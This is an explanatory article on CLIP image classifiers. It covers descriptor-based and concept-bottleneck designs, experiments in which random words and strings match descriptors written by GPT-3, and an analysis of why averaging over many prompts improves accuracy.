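# Random words and nonsense descriptors in CLIP image classifiers

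## How CLIP classifies images with descriptions and concept lists

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a computer vision model that OpenAI released in 2021. It turns images and text into vectors, lists of several hundred numbers, in a shared space where a picture and a fitting caption lie close together. This lets anyone build an image classifier from just the names of the classes, without labelled photographs. From 2022 onwards, researchers also had a language model write lists of visual features for each class, such as "a grid pattern" for a waffle. Some of the resulting classifiers were more accurate than plain CLIP, and the lists also seemed to give a reason for each decision. But in many of these experiments, random characters, random dictionary words and vocabulary from unrelated subjects give about the same accuracy. What this finding means depends on where the text enters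 the classifier, which differs considerably between the two common designs.

### Scoring an image against a text

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it. The model has two encoders, that is, two neural networks whose output is a vector. The image encoder $E_I$ takes a picture and the text encoder $E_T$ takes a string of text. Training went in batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. Each step adjusted both encoders so that the vectors of the true pairs pointed in more similar directions, and those of the mismatched pairs in less similar ones. The measure of agreement is cosine similarity,

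$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which equals 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for two vectors at right angles.

Classification reuses this comparison. The user puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {class}.", and the predicted class is the one whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector:

$$\hat{c}=\arg\max_{c}\ \cos\big(E_I(x),\,E_T(\text{“A photo of a }c\text{.”})\big).$$

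Here $x$ is the image and $c$ runs over all the classes. Researchers call the procedure zero-shot because it needs no training images from the target dataset. Radford and colleagues point out that it is still a linear classifier, with one vector of weights per class. CLIP's text encoder produces these weights from the class name, whereas an ordinary linear classifier learns them from examples.

The words around the class name also affect accuracy. Internet captions are rarely a single word, and a single word can be ambiguous. ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, has one class for the bird called a crane and another for the construction machine. The template "A photo of a {class}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the bare name. Radford and colleagues gained another 3.5 points by averaging the text vectors of 80 different templates, including "A photo of a big {class}",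 a method called prompt ensembling. Together, these changes added almost five points without any description of what the classes look like.

The text encoder splits its input into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of about 49,000, many of them shorter than a word. The later experiments are possible because the encoder can therefore turn any string of letters, whether "waffle" or "jmhj", into a vector that CLIP can compare with an image.

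### Classification by description

A class name says little about what to look for in a picture. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, which features help to distinguish each class in a photo. The answers are the descriptors: colours, shapes, parts, and sometimes objects that tend to appear nearby, such as a stop sign for a school bus. Each descriptor goes into a prompt of the form "{class} which has {descriptor}", and the score of a class is the mean similarity over its prompts:

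$$s(c,x)=\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c}\cos\big(E_I(x),\,E_T(p_{c,i})\big).$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of prompts for class $c$, $p_{c,i}$ is the $i$-th of them, and each term of the sum is CLIP's similarity between that prompt and the image $x$. The classifier picks the class with the highest score. Because the score is a sum, a feature that is not visible in the image lowers it without ruling the class out. Dividing by $n_c$ lets classes have lists of different lengths.

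Take a photograph of a waffle and only two classes, waffle and pancake. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the plain prompts give 0.29 for "A photo of a waffle." and 0.30 for "A photo of a pancake." Plain CLIP then gets the picture wrong. Now let the waffle have the descriptors "a round shape", "a grid pattern" and "a golden-brown colour", with similarities of 0.31, 0.33 and 0.29, and let the pancake have "a round shape", "a smooth surface" and "a golden-brown colour", with 0.30, 0.26 and 0.28. The scores are

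$$s(\text{waffle},x)=\frac{0.31+0.33+0.29}{3}=0.31,\qquad s(\text{pancake},x)=\frac{0.30+0.26+0.28}{3}=0.28,$$

and the prediction is correct. The apparent explanation is in the individual terms. The grid pattern has the highest similarity on the waffle's side, and the smooth surface pulls the pancake down. But the first prompt in full is "waffle which has a round shape", and the word "waffle" stands in the other two as well. The 0.33 is the similarity of the image to a waffle with a grid pattern, and nobody can tell from that number how much of it the grid contributes. Menon and Vondrick had a sensible reason for keeping the class name, namely that descriptors are relative to the class: a long tail on a mouse is still shorter than a short tail on an elephant.

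With the image encoder ViT-B/32, one of the smaller versions of CLIP, Menon and Vondrick reported that descriptors raised accuracy from 58.46% to 62.97% on ImageNet and from 43.84% to 48.94% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. The gain was only 0.62 points on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, where one might expect descriptors to help most. The ImageNet gain also depends on the baseline. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) used "A photo of a" to begin prompts both with and without descriptors, and measured 63.12% and 62.01% respectively. Much of the original gain therefore seems to come from the prompt template used in the comparison rather than from the descriptors.

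### Concept bottlenecks

The second design builds on an older one, the concept bottleneck, a classifier that first scores an image on a list of named concepts and then predicts the class from those scores alone. According to *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024), Pang Wei Koh and colleagues coined the term in 2020 and trained the concept layer on labels that people had assigned by hand. Such labels are expensive, and CLIP made it possible to avoid them because it can score any image against any phrase.

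In the simplest version, let $z=E_I(x)$ be the image vector and let $t_1,\dots,t_K$ be the texts of $K$ concepts. The first step computes one score per concept and the second step combines them:

$$a_k=\cos\big(z,\,E_T(t_k)\big),\qquad \hat{c}=\arg\max_{c}\Big(b_c+\sum_{k=1}^{K}W_{c,k}\,a_k\Big).$$

$W_{c,k}$ is the weight of concept $k$ for class $c$, learned from labelled images, and $b_c$ is a constant for the class. If the waffle photograph scores 0.27 on "a grid pattern", 0.24 on "maple syrup" and 0.15 on "feathers" (again invented), and the weights for the class waffle are 5, 3 and −2, the concepts contribute 1.35, 0.72 and −0.30 to the class score. None of the three texts contains the word "waffle", so only the weights link the concepts to the class.

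*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) introduced LaBo, which follows this scheme closely. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, a second language model splits them into shorter phrases, and a string match deletes the class name. A selection procedure then keeps 50 phrases per class by default, favouring a varied set and phrases that CLIP associates with few classes. This makes 10,000 concepts for the 200 birds of CUB. LaBo uses CLIP's scores unchanged, and training adjusts only the weights from concepts to classes. Each phrase starts with a higher weight for the class GPT-3 wrote it for.

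The usual baseline for such a model is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on the image vectors without concepts. Across eleven datasets, LaBo averaged 85.72% accuracy with all training images, compared with 87.38% for the linear probe. With one training image per class, LaBo averaged 63.35% and the linear probe 51.69%. Yang and colleagues also tried picking the 50 phrases at random from the sentences about each class. This lowered accuracy by almost four points with one image per class, but by less than one point with all the training images. Choosing the text carefully seems to matter mainly when labelled images are scarce.

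*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) adds a second trained layer. The model can be built from any image network, such as a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, in four steps.

1. GPT-3 lists the important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it and its superclasses. Filters then delete phrases longer than 30 characters, near-duplicates, phrases that CLIP hardly matches to any training image, and phrases too similar to a class name.
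2. CLIP scores every training image against every remaining concept, and the image network computes its own features for the same images.
3. A linear layer learns to turn the network's features into concept scores that rise and fall across the training images as CLIP's scores do. Concepts that the layer cannot imitate well enough drop out.
4. A final linear layer learns the classes from the concept scores, under a penalty that leaves only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

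On ImageNet, the resulting model used 4,505 concepts and reached 71.95% accuracy, compared with 76.13% for the original network. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) still uses the same prompt templates, with newer language models alongside GPT-3, and *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies the same limits on the concepts' length and similarity to class names.

### Where the two designs differ

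Classification by description involves no training and includes the class name in every prompt. A concept bottleneck of the kind just described has a layer trained on labelled images, and its texts normally omit the class name. The filters for class names are imperfect, so in LaBo one of the three highest-weighted concepts for the flower "barbeton daisy" is "member of the daisy family". Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, distinguish between the two approaches in much the same way, separating methods that repeat the class name in every description from methods that do not. They note that trained bottlenecks can be counted in the second group.

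A nonsense phrase therefore has a different role in each design. In the first, it is added to a prompt that still names the class, as in "waffle, which has foot loud". In the second, "foot loud" is a text with no connection to any class, and its score is one of hundreds or thousands. The labelled images then determine how much that score counts towards each class, such as waffle or pancake. An explanation of why nonsense works in one design may not apply to the other.

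The case for interpretability was similar for both methods. Menon and Vondrick called their classifier explainable by construction, since its prediction is an average of similarities to sentences that a person can read. They could also edit those sentences. GPT-3's description of a wedding had the groom in a tuxedo, and adding garments such as the dashiki and the kimono raised accuracy on weddings from other cultures. In the Label-free model, each concept's contribution to a class is its normalised score times its weight. For one photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, "a red head" contributed the most. The model wrongly labelled another image a poke bonnet, and when Oikarinen and colleagues set the score of "a hat" to zero, the prediction changed to the correct class, a strainer.

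This reasoning relies on two claims. The first, that the listed numbers add up to the decision, is true by the formulas above. The second is that the number next to "a red head" measures whether the picture shows a red head. The formulas do not guarantee this, and high accuracy supports it only if wrong words would lower accuracy.

### The nonsense controls

Researchers have tested this by replacing the curated text and measuring accuracy again. Roth and colleagues used random strings and random words, matched in length to the dataset's average class name. They also reassigned GPT-3's descriptors, for instance by swapping whole lists between classes or by giving every class the same few random descriptors. Ma and colleagues also assigned descriptions to classes at random, but removed the class name. For trained bottlenecks, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive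 Attributes for Visual Recognition*, drew concepts of one to five words from the entire English vocabulary.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) used 2,500 strings of random letters and, separately, the nouns, verbs and adjectives of a Wikipedia article on Roman law. The second list includes common words such as "fifth", "links" and "handle" as well as "jurisprudentes". Some of the paper's results are labelled "random words" although the concepts are strings of letters. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) uses a control that is only partly random. It puts "bird" before each random word, as in "bird pizza", so that the models that annotate the images will still mark some of them as positive.

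The most drastic control uses no text. Srivastava and colleagues analysed a concept layer with weights drawn from a normal distribution, and Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) used such random layers as a comparison in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. This control applies only to trained bottlenecks, because the random scores need a trained layer on top to connect them to the classes.

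| Control | What replaces the curated text | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | Characters that form no word, such as "jmhj, !J#m" | Word meaning | A text vector for each string |
| Random words | Dictionary words drawn without regard to the task, such as "foot loud" | Deliberate relevance to the task | Words with ordinary meanings |
| Unrelated real vocabulary | Words from an article on Roman law | Deliberate relevance to the images | Real words from a common source |
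| Descriptors moved between classes | For example, a parrot's descriptors under "waffle" | The match between description and class | Descriptions written for recognising objects |
| Untrained random layer | Random weights that correspond to no text | Text and the text encoder | Scores computed from the image features |

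## Random words and characters in place of descriptors

Some of GPT-3's descriptors cannot help anyone recognise what a photograph shows. Roth and colleagues found "a sour and spicy smell" among them, and noticed that one class could have both "steamed" and "fried". Other descriptors fit the wrong meaning of the class name. Those for the dish Peking duck included "webbed feet". In a set of aircraft photographs, the Tornado, a fighter jet, had "dark, rotating funnel-shaped cloud" and "heavy precipitation", while the A300, an airliner, had "two lens ports" and "a mode dial", evidently written for a camera. Lists with such faults still raised CLIP's average accuracy, so it was doubtful that the descriptors' meaning was responsible.

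When Roth and colleagues gave every class the same few randomly chosen GPT-3 descriptors, average accuracy fell only from 58.56% to 58.16%. They then stopped using GPT-3 and added random text to the class names instead, a method they called WaffleCLIP.

### How WaffleCLIP builds its prompts

Roth and colleagues match the length of the random words and strings to a dataset's class names, using the average number of words per name and the average number of characters per word. If the names average two words of four characters each, a random string might be "aks@, pg2f". This way, they don't have to tune the length on each dataset.

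Each random text then takes the place of a descriptor. Two prompts for the class waffle could be "A photo of a waffle, which has foot loud." and "A photo of a waffle, which has jmhj, !J#m." By default, each class has 15 such pairs, or 30 prompts. The scoring is the same as in classification by description.

Every class gets the same 30 random endings, so if the prompts for waffle end in "foot loud" and "jmhj, !J#m", the prompts for pancake do too. GPT-3's descriptors differ between classes and could in principle help to tell a waffle from a pancake. Because the random endings contain no information about the class, two classes can differ only in their names and in how the text encoder combines each name with the endings.

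The number 30 is not critical. A single pair beat plain CLIP on average, four pairs came close to GPT-3's descriptors, and using very many pairs gave little further improvement. Because any one set of random text could do well by chance, Roth and colleagues repeated each test seven times with new text and reported the mean.

### Accuracy on the first eight datasets

The main comparison used the eight datasets on which Menon and Vondrick had tested their descriptors: ImageNet, CUB, EuroSAT, ImageNetV2 (newer test images for the ImageNet classes), Places365 (scenes), Food101 (dishes), Oxford Pets (cat and dog breeds) and DTD (textures such as "banded" or "braided"). The table gives accuracy in per cent for the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP. Its last column shows the lowest and highest of the seven runs, taken from the result files that Roth (2023) released with the code.

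| Dataset | Plain CLIP | GPT-3 descriptors | Random text, mean | Random text, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.01 | 63.12 | 63.31 | 63.13 to 63.42 |
| ImageNetV2 | 54.71 | 55.82 | 55.92 | 55.74 to 56.11 |
| CUB | 51.28 | 52.47 | 52.38 | 52.24 to 52.61 |
| EuroSAT | 40.78 | 43.29 | 44.31 | 42.15 to 45.71 |
| Places365 | 39.12 | 40.47 | 40.56 | 40.39 to 40.62 |
| Food101 | 82.59 | 82.79 | 83.25 | 83.07 to 83.73 |
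| Oxford Pets | 85.06 | 86.54 | 85.70 | 85.36 to 85.99 |
| DTD | 43.18 | 43.99 | 43.16 | 42.87 to 43.51 |
| Mean | 57.34 | 58.56 | 58.57 | |

The two averages differ by a hundredth of a point, partly because small differences on individual datasets cancel out. On four datasets, the result for GPT-3's descriptors lies within the range of the random runs. Every random run did better than GPT-3's descriptors on Food101 and, narrowly, on ImageNet, but worse on Oxford Pets and DTD. On DTD, a dataset of textures, random text brought no gain over plain CLIP.

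These ranges also cover only the variation that comes from the choice of random text. Roth and colleagues drew that text seven times but used a single set of GPT-3 descriptors, so their experiment doesn't measure how much accuracy would vary if GPT-3 wrote the descriptors again.

With two other versions of CLIP, random text scored slightly lower than GPT-3's descriptors. The larger ViT-L/14 averaged 67.34% accuracy with plain prompts, 69.14% with GPT-3's descriptors and 68.95% with random text. For ResNet-50, an older image encoder design, the figures were 52.51%, 54.77% and 54.20%. With all three encoders, GPT-3's descriptors gave higher accuracy on Oxford Pets and DTD, and random text did better on Food101 and ImageNet. With ViT-L/14, random text lowered accuracy on Oxford Pets from 93.30% to 91.98%.

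Methods with equal accuracy can still make different predictions. Roth and colleagues counted the images on which each method corrected a wrong answer from plain CLIP or made a right answer wrong. GPT-3's descriptors changed significantly more of these answers than random text did, even on EuroSAT and Food101, where random text was more accurate. In the released result files, an equal mix of random text and GPT-3 descriptors averages about 58.9% accuracy with ViT-B/32, 69.5% with ViT-L/14 and 55.1% with ResNet-50, each about a third of a point above the better of the two alone. Real descriptors thus seem to add something that random text lacks, but this need not be their meaning. Roth and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to another form of averaging over varied prompts.

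### The weight of EuroSAT

EuroSAT affects these averages more than the other datasets do. It has only ten classes, some with names as general as "Industrial" or "Residential", so a small shift in one class's score can change the predicted class of a large share of the images. The seven random runs with ViT-B/32 spread over 3.6 points on EuroSAT, compared with 0.7 points or less on each of the other datasets. Since the overall average covers eight datasets, this spread alone can change it by more than 0.4 points. Results on EuroSAT also vary between laboratories. Ma and colleagues report 47.33% for GPT-3's descriptors with the same version of CLIP, four points more than Roth and colleagues measured.

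Without EuroSAT, the averages over the other seven datasets are 59.7% for plain CLIP, 60.7% for GPT-3's descriptors and 60.6% for random text. The descriptors and random text are still nearly tied, with the descriptors ahead by 0.13 points. Excluding EuroSAT also changes the descriptors' lead with the other two encoders. The lead grows from 0.2 to 0.6 points with ViT-L/14, because random text did better on EuroSAT, and shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2 points with ResNet-50, because the descriptors did better there.

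The recalculation also shows how small the gains are. With ViT-B/32, GPT-3's descriptors improve on the bare class name by 1.04 points, or about one image in a hundred, and random text improves on it by 0.90. The experiment is good evidence that most of the gain from descriptors does not depend on their meaning. It is much weaker evidence that CLIP cannot use descriptions, because good descriptors may help on some images while bad ones, such as the storm cloud for the fighter jet, do harm on others. For the same reason, a half-point lead for real descriptors would be weak evidence that the classifier recognises the features they name.

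### Other datasets and other kinds of nonsense

Roth and colleagues added three datasets with classes that are hard to tell apart, again using ViT-B/32. On Flowers102, plain CLIP reached 62.89%, GPT-3's descriptors 64.01% and random text 66.27%. On Stanford Cars, the descriptors lowered accuracy from 58.54% to 57.08%, while random text raised it to 58.91%. They suspect that GPT-3 wrote nearly the same generic list for several BMW models, which would make their text vectors too similar. The descriptors beat random text only on the aircraft dataset, by 26.94% to 25.66%.

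With these three included and EuroSAT left out, random text leads by 57.5% to 57.3%. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of datasets, and both leads are too small to mean much.

Random text did better on three test sets that depart from ordinary ImageNet photographs:

| Test set | Plain CLIP | GPT-3 descriptors | Random text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R (renditions of the objects) | 65.97 | 65.12 | 67.31 |
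| ImageNet-S (sketches) | 40.73 | 41.09 | 42.00 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to be difficult) | 29.63 | 29.19 | 31.52 |

GPT-3's descriptors were worse than the plain prompt on two of the three. One plausible reason is that descriptors written for photographs include colours and materials that drawings do not have, though Roth and colleagues did not test this.

The kind of nonsense matters about as much as the choice between nonsense and real descriptors. On the original eight datasets, Roth and colleagues also tried 30 endings made only of words or only of characters:

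| Added text | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words and characters | 58.57 | 68.95 | 54.20 |
| Random words only | 58.18 | 68.73 | 55.24 |
| Random characters only | 58.59 | 68.02 | 53.79 |
| GPT-3 descriptors | 58.56 | 69.14 | 54.77 |

With ResNet-50, random words alone beat GPT-3's descriptors by half a point, while random characters alone did worse by one point. With ViT-L/14, both did worse than GPT-3's descriptors. Roth and colleagues chose a mixture of the two as their default because it was the most consistent across encoders. If they had chosen random words alone, their main ResNet-50 result would have been slightly better than GPT-3's instead of slightly worse.

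### Later replications

Newer language models write better descriptors than GPT-3 did, so the tie might reflect the poor quality of the original lists. *Enhancing Visual Classification using Comparative Descriptors* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with descriptors from the newer GPT-4o, using ViT-B/32 on 13 datasets. Plain CLIP averaged 57.55%, GPT-4o's descriptors 59.05% and random text 58.82%. The descriptors beat random text on ten of the 13 datasets, mostly by less than half a point. Without EuroSAT, one of the three exceptions, the descriptors lead by 60.5% to 60.1%. This is still close to a tie, but it favours real descriptors more clearly than the original result did.

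Lee and colleagues also asked GPT-4o how to tell each class from the classes with the most similar names, according to CLIP's text encoder, instead of asking for the features of the class. These comparative descriptors averaged 59.97%, more than a point above random text. However, each class was compared with several others and so had more descriptors than usual, and they set the number of comparisons separately for each dataset. When they kept only five randomly chosen descriptors per class, the average fell to 58.66%, compared with 58.31% for ordinary GPT-4o descriptors under the same limit. Comparative descriptors seem to be better than ordinary ones, but five of them did no better than WaffleCLIP's 30 random texts, so much of their lead over random text may come from the number of prompts.

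Ma and colleagues report a similar case with FuDD, a method by Esfandiarpoor and Bach that also asks a language model for differences between classes. FuDD beat random text on all seven datasets in their comparison, by 0.8 to 1.9 points, using up to 1,842 descriptions per class. Ma and colleagues' own method needs far fewer, because it uses labelled images to select the descriptions that separate similar classes. With five descriptions per class, added to the class name in the usual way, it reached 55.89% on CUB and 48.83% on DTD, compared with 52.38% and 43.16% for random text. On ImageNet it was behind, with 61.59% against 63.31%. Careful selection can therefore beat random text, but the labelled images give it information that WaffleCLIP does not have.

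*MultiModal Fine-tuning with Synthetic Captions* (2026) reports the clearest failure to reproduce the tie between random text and descriptors from a language model. It includes both methods as baselines on eight datasets, without EuroSAT. With ViT-B/32, average accuracy was 59.30% for plain CLIP, 60.04% for random text and 61.40% for descriptors. With ResNet-50, the figures were 55.45%, 57.05% and 58.31%. Descriptors beat random text on seven of the eight datasets with each encoder. On DTD, which has 1,880 test images, they led by three points with ViT-B/32, or about 58 images.

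This result may come partly from the study's implementation. The study used OpenAI's weights for CLIP, but its plain baseline is well below that of Roth and colleagues (59.29% instead of 62.01% on ImageNet, and 56.42% instead of 62.89% on Flowers102), so something else in the setup must differ. On Flowers102, random text led the descriptors by more than two points in Roth and colleagues' results but trailed them by more than four in this study. The study also describes WaffleCLIP as replacing portions of the language model's descriptions with random strings, whereas the original method uses no such descriptions.

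The next table excludes EuroSAT from every comparison. The last column shows how much random text improves on plain CLIP, as a percentage of how much descriptors improve on it, so 100% would mean the two gains are equal.

| Experiment | Datasets | Plain CLIP | Descriptors | Random text | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues, ViT-B/32 | 7 | 59.7 | 60.7 | 60.6 | 87% |
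| The same, with the three added datasets | 10 | 56.4 | 57.3 | 57.5 | 121% |
| Roth and colleagues, ViT-L/14 | 7 | 69.0 | 70.6 | 70.1 | 66% |
| Roth and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 7 | 56.0 | 57.7 | 57.5 | 86% |
| Lee and colleagues, ViT-B/32 | 12 | 58.9 | 60.5 | 60.1 | 72% |
| *MultiModal Fine-tuning with Synthetic Captions*, ViT-B/32 | 8 | 59.3 | 61.4 | 60.0 | 35% |
| *MultiModal Fine-tuning with Synthetic Captions*, ResNet-50 | 8 | 55.5 | 58.3 | 57.1 | 56% |

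Random text improves accuracy over the plain prompt in every row of the table. Real descriptors improve it more in all rows but one, though the difference between descriptors and random text exceeds one point only in the 2026 study. "About the same accuracy" is a fair summary of the original experiment. Across all the tests, it is safer to say that descriptors give a small gain over the plain prompt, and that random text gives at least a third of that gain and usually most of it. Textures are the most consistent exception, since descriptors beat random text on DTD in every experiment in the table.

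*Beyond Accuracy* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found comparable accuracy for random and real descriptors with ViT-L/14 on two sets of bird photographs and on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday objects. Its random prompts also contained a broad category word, which can raise accuracy by itself. In *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024), ImageNet accuracy rose from 67.93% with descriptors by GPT-3.5 to 68.42% with descriptors by GPT-4o. *microCLIP* (2025) reports a gain of 3.12 points on Flowers102 when GPT-4o replaces GPT-3. Using a better language model to write descriptors can therefore raise accuracy as much as using descriptors instead of random text. On satellite and aerial images, however, *Beyond Templates* (2026) found no consistent advantage for descriptions by the language model LLaMA-3.1 over templates written for the subject.

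All the direct comparisons with random text described here use OpenAI's original CLIP models from 2021. Newer models of the same type are far more accurate. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) reports that Google's SigLIP 2 reaches 85.01% on ImageNet from class names and templates alone, about ten points more than ViT-L/14 achieved with either kind of added text. The results for the 2021 models don't show whether a stronger text encoder would make better use of a real description or leave less for any added text to improve.

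## Why averaging prompts helps even when the added text is nonsense

WaffleCLIP compares an image with each class name 30 times, adding different text after the name each time. Roth and colleagues attribute its gain over plain CLIP to ensembling: each comparison is slightly off, the errors differ from prompt to prompt, and averaging cancels many of them. Ma and colleagues liken this to test-time augmentation, in which a classifier averages its results over several altered copies of an input. A short derivation shows when the errors should cancel, and several experiments can be used to check it.

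### A prompt's vector as a sum

CLIP turns a whole prompt into one vector, with no separate vectors for the class name and the text after it. However, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, found that the vector of a phrase such as "a red bike" is often close to a sum of one vector for the colour and one for the object. The same split works for a class name and a descriptor. Let $u_{c,d}$ be the text vector for class $c$ with added text $d$, scaled to length 1. Then

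$$u_{c,d}=m+a_c+b_d+r_{c,d}.$$

Here $m$ is the average over all classes and all the texts one might add. The class part $a_c$ is the average for class $c$ minus $m$, and the descriptor part $b_d$ is the average for text $d$ minus $m$. The interaction $r_{c,d}$ is the remainder, which is the effect of combining this name with this text. For example, "green house" has a strong interaction because the two words together have a meaning of their own.

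Suppose that all classes share the same added texts $d_1,\dots,d_n$, as in WaffleCLIP, and let $z$ be the image vector, also of length 1. The score of a class is the mean similarity over its prompts:

$$s(c,x)=z\cdot m+z\cdot a_c+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}z\cdot b_{d_i}+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}z\cdot r_{c,d_i}.$$

The terms with $m$ and $b$ are the same for every class, so they cannot affect which class has the highest score. Only the class part and the average interaction matter. By definition, the interactions of a class average to zero over all possible texts. If the texts are independent random draws, the typical size of the average interaction over $n$ prompts falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. With 30 prompts, it is less than a fifth of its size with one.

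Now suppose that each class has its own random texts. The descriptor parts then differ between classes, and comparing class $c$ with class $c'$ involves an additional error,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}z\cdot\big(b_{d_{c,i}}-b_{d_{c',i}}\big),$$

where $d_{c,i}$ is the $i$-th text of class $c$. This error also shrinks as $n$ grows, but with few prompts it can be large.

An example with invented numbers illustrates both effects, leaving out $m$'s separate role. Before any text is added, a photograph of a waffle has a similarity of 0.30 to "waffle" and 0.29 to "pancake". Adding "foot loud" lowers both similarities by 0.03, and the interaction then changes them by −0.008 for "waffle" and +0.006 for "pancake". Adding "jmhj, !J#m" instead lowers both by 0.05, with interactions of +0.005 for "waffle" and −0.004 for "pancake".

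| Added text | Waffle | Pancake |
|---|---|---|
| "foot loud" | 0.262 | 0.266 |
| "jmhj, !J#m" | 0.255 | 0.236 |
| Mean of both | 0.2585 | 0.251 |

"Foot loud" alone gives the wrong answer, and the average gives the right one. But if the waffle prompt contains only "jmhj, !J#m" and the pancake prompt only "foot loud", the pancake scores higher, 0.266 to 0.255, mainly because "foot loud" lowers similarity to the image less than "jmhj, !J#m" does.

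### How far the simplified model holds

Any set of vectors can be split this way, because the interaction is whatever the other terms leave over. The explanation does assume that interactions behave like independent random errors. Scaling each vector to length 1 already violates this assumption slightly, because the same text can then shift different class vectors by different amounts.

Normalisation also affects the result when a classifier averages the vectors instead of the similarities and then rescales the average to length 1, because this divides each class's score by a different number. Liang and Davis (2025), in *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts*, compared the two procedures using descriptions from a language model. On UCF-101, a dataset of human actions, averaging vectors gave 79.76% accuracy and averaging similarities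 gave 76.79%. On their four other datasets, the two procedures differed by at most 1.2 points, and neither was always better.

The class part also depends on which texts one averages over. The derivation explains why the average over random texts stabilizes as their number grows, but not why that average should classify better than "A photo of a waffle." Whether it does is an empirical question, and Trager and colleagues provide some evidence with real adjectives. On MIT-States, which contains photographs labelled with an attribute and an object, they averaged the vectors of "an image of a {attribute} {object}" over all attributes. The averages identified the object in 50.8% of images, compared with 49.3% for a prompt that named only the object. On UT Zappos, which contains shoe photographs, the figures were 55.3% and 51.0%.

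### The effect of a single phrase

*Descriptor and Word Soups* (Liao, Tsiligkaridis and Kulis, 2023) reports that the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP reached 67.1% accuracy on ImageNet with the plain prompt. Accuracy fell to 62.0% with "soviet vbulletin inexpensive" after every class name, and to 59.7% with "ideal ips filename". If the added phrase did not interact with the class names, accuracy would have stayed the same.

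The similarity measurements for "soviet vbulletin inexpensive" fit the derivation well. The phrase raised the average similarity between an image and the text of its own class from 0.301 to 0.320, and the similarity to the texts of other classes from 0.173 to 0.195. So most of the change is common to all classes and cancels when the classes are compared. The five-point loss comes from the part that differs between classes.

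GPT-3 generated nearly six descriptors per ImageNet class, several thousand in total. In tests by Liao and colleagues, only about 1,200 of them raised accuracy when added individually to every class name. Yet averaging 16 descriptors chosen at random gave 67.9% accuracy, higher than the plain prompt. Descriptors that mostly lower accuracy individually can therefore raise it when averaged, probably because their errors cancel.

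Templates and classes also interact in newer models. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* reports that "a origami {class}" was the worst of seven templates for SigLIP 2 on ImageNet but by far the best for the class polecat, with 84% accuracy against 52% for the next best template. ImageNet's polecat images don't show origami, but only about a third of them are labelled correctly, so the template may have matched the labelling errors.

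### Shared, separate, scrambled and swapped lists

The derivation implies that nonsense is safer when all classes share it. Roth and colleagues tested this by rearranging GPT-3's descriptors in four ways. They gave all classes the same random list, gave each class a separate random list, scrambled the words within each class's own list, and swapped whole lists between classes. The table shows average accuracy on their original eight datasets. For ViT-B/32, it also shows the average without EuroSAT, because accuracy on that dataset varies so much between runs. The figures for the other two encoders come from Roth and colleagues' supplementary material.

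| Descriptors | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/32 without EuroSAT | ViT-L/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain CLIP) | 57.34 | 59.71 | 67.34 | 52.51 |
| GPT-3's own lists | 58.56 | 60.74 | 69.14 | 54.77 |
| One random list shared by all classes | 58.16 | 60.79 | 68.80 | 54.71 |
| Shared list, twice as long | 58.29 | 60.94 | 69.18 | 55.02 |
| Separate random list for each class | 56.82 | 59.68 | 67.57 | 53.32 |
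| Separate lists, five times as long | 58.02 | 60.80 | 68.93 | 54.90 |
| Words scrambled within a class's list | 57.55 | 59.99 | 67.91 | 54.31 |
| Whole lists swapped between classes | 55.03 | 58.08 | 65.69 | 51.72 |

Separate random lists scored 1.2 to 1.4 points lower than a shared list with every encoder. With ViT-B/32 they also scored below plain CLIP, although that gap nearly disappears without EuroSAT. Making the separate lists five times as long recovered almost all of the loss. Both results are to be expected if the descriptor parts cancel in a shared list but average out only slowly in separate ones.

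Shuffling descriptors can lower accuracy, most clearly when classes swap whole lists. Swapping reduced it by about three points with each of the three encoders, leaving all of them below plain CLIP. Random lists mix descriptors from many classes, so their errors differ and averaging can reduce them. A swapped list contains only the descriptors of one wrong class. If the waffle class gets all the parrot descriptors, each one raises the waffle score on pictures of parrots, and averaging cannot remove an error that all the prompts share.

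Swapping descriptors between classes lowers accuracy more when the classes differ more. With ViT-B/32, it lowered accuracy from 40.47% to 35.52% on the scenes of Places365 and from 43.99% to 38.42% on the textures of DTD. It made almost no difference on the 200 bird species of CUB (52.47% before, 52.52% after) and lowered accuracy on Oxford Pets by only a quarter of a point. CLIP evidently responds to the content of descriptors enough that a forest's descriptors make it worse at recognizing kitchens, but one bird's descriptors work just as well for another bird.

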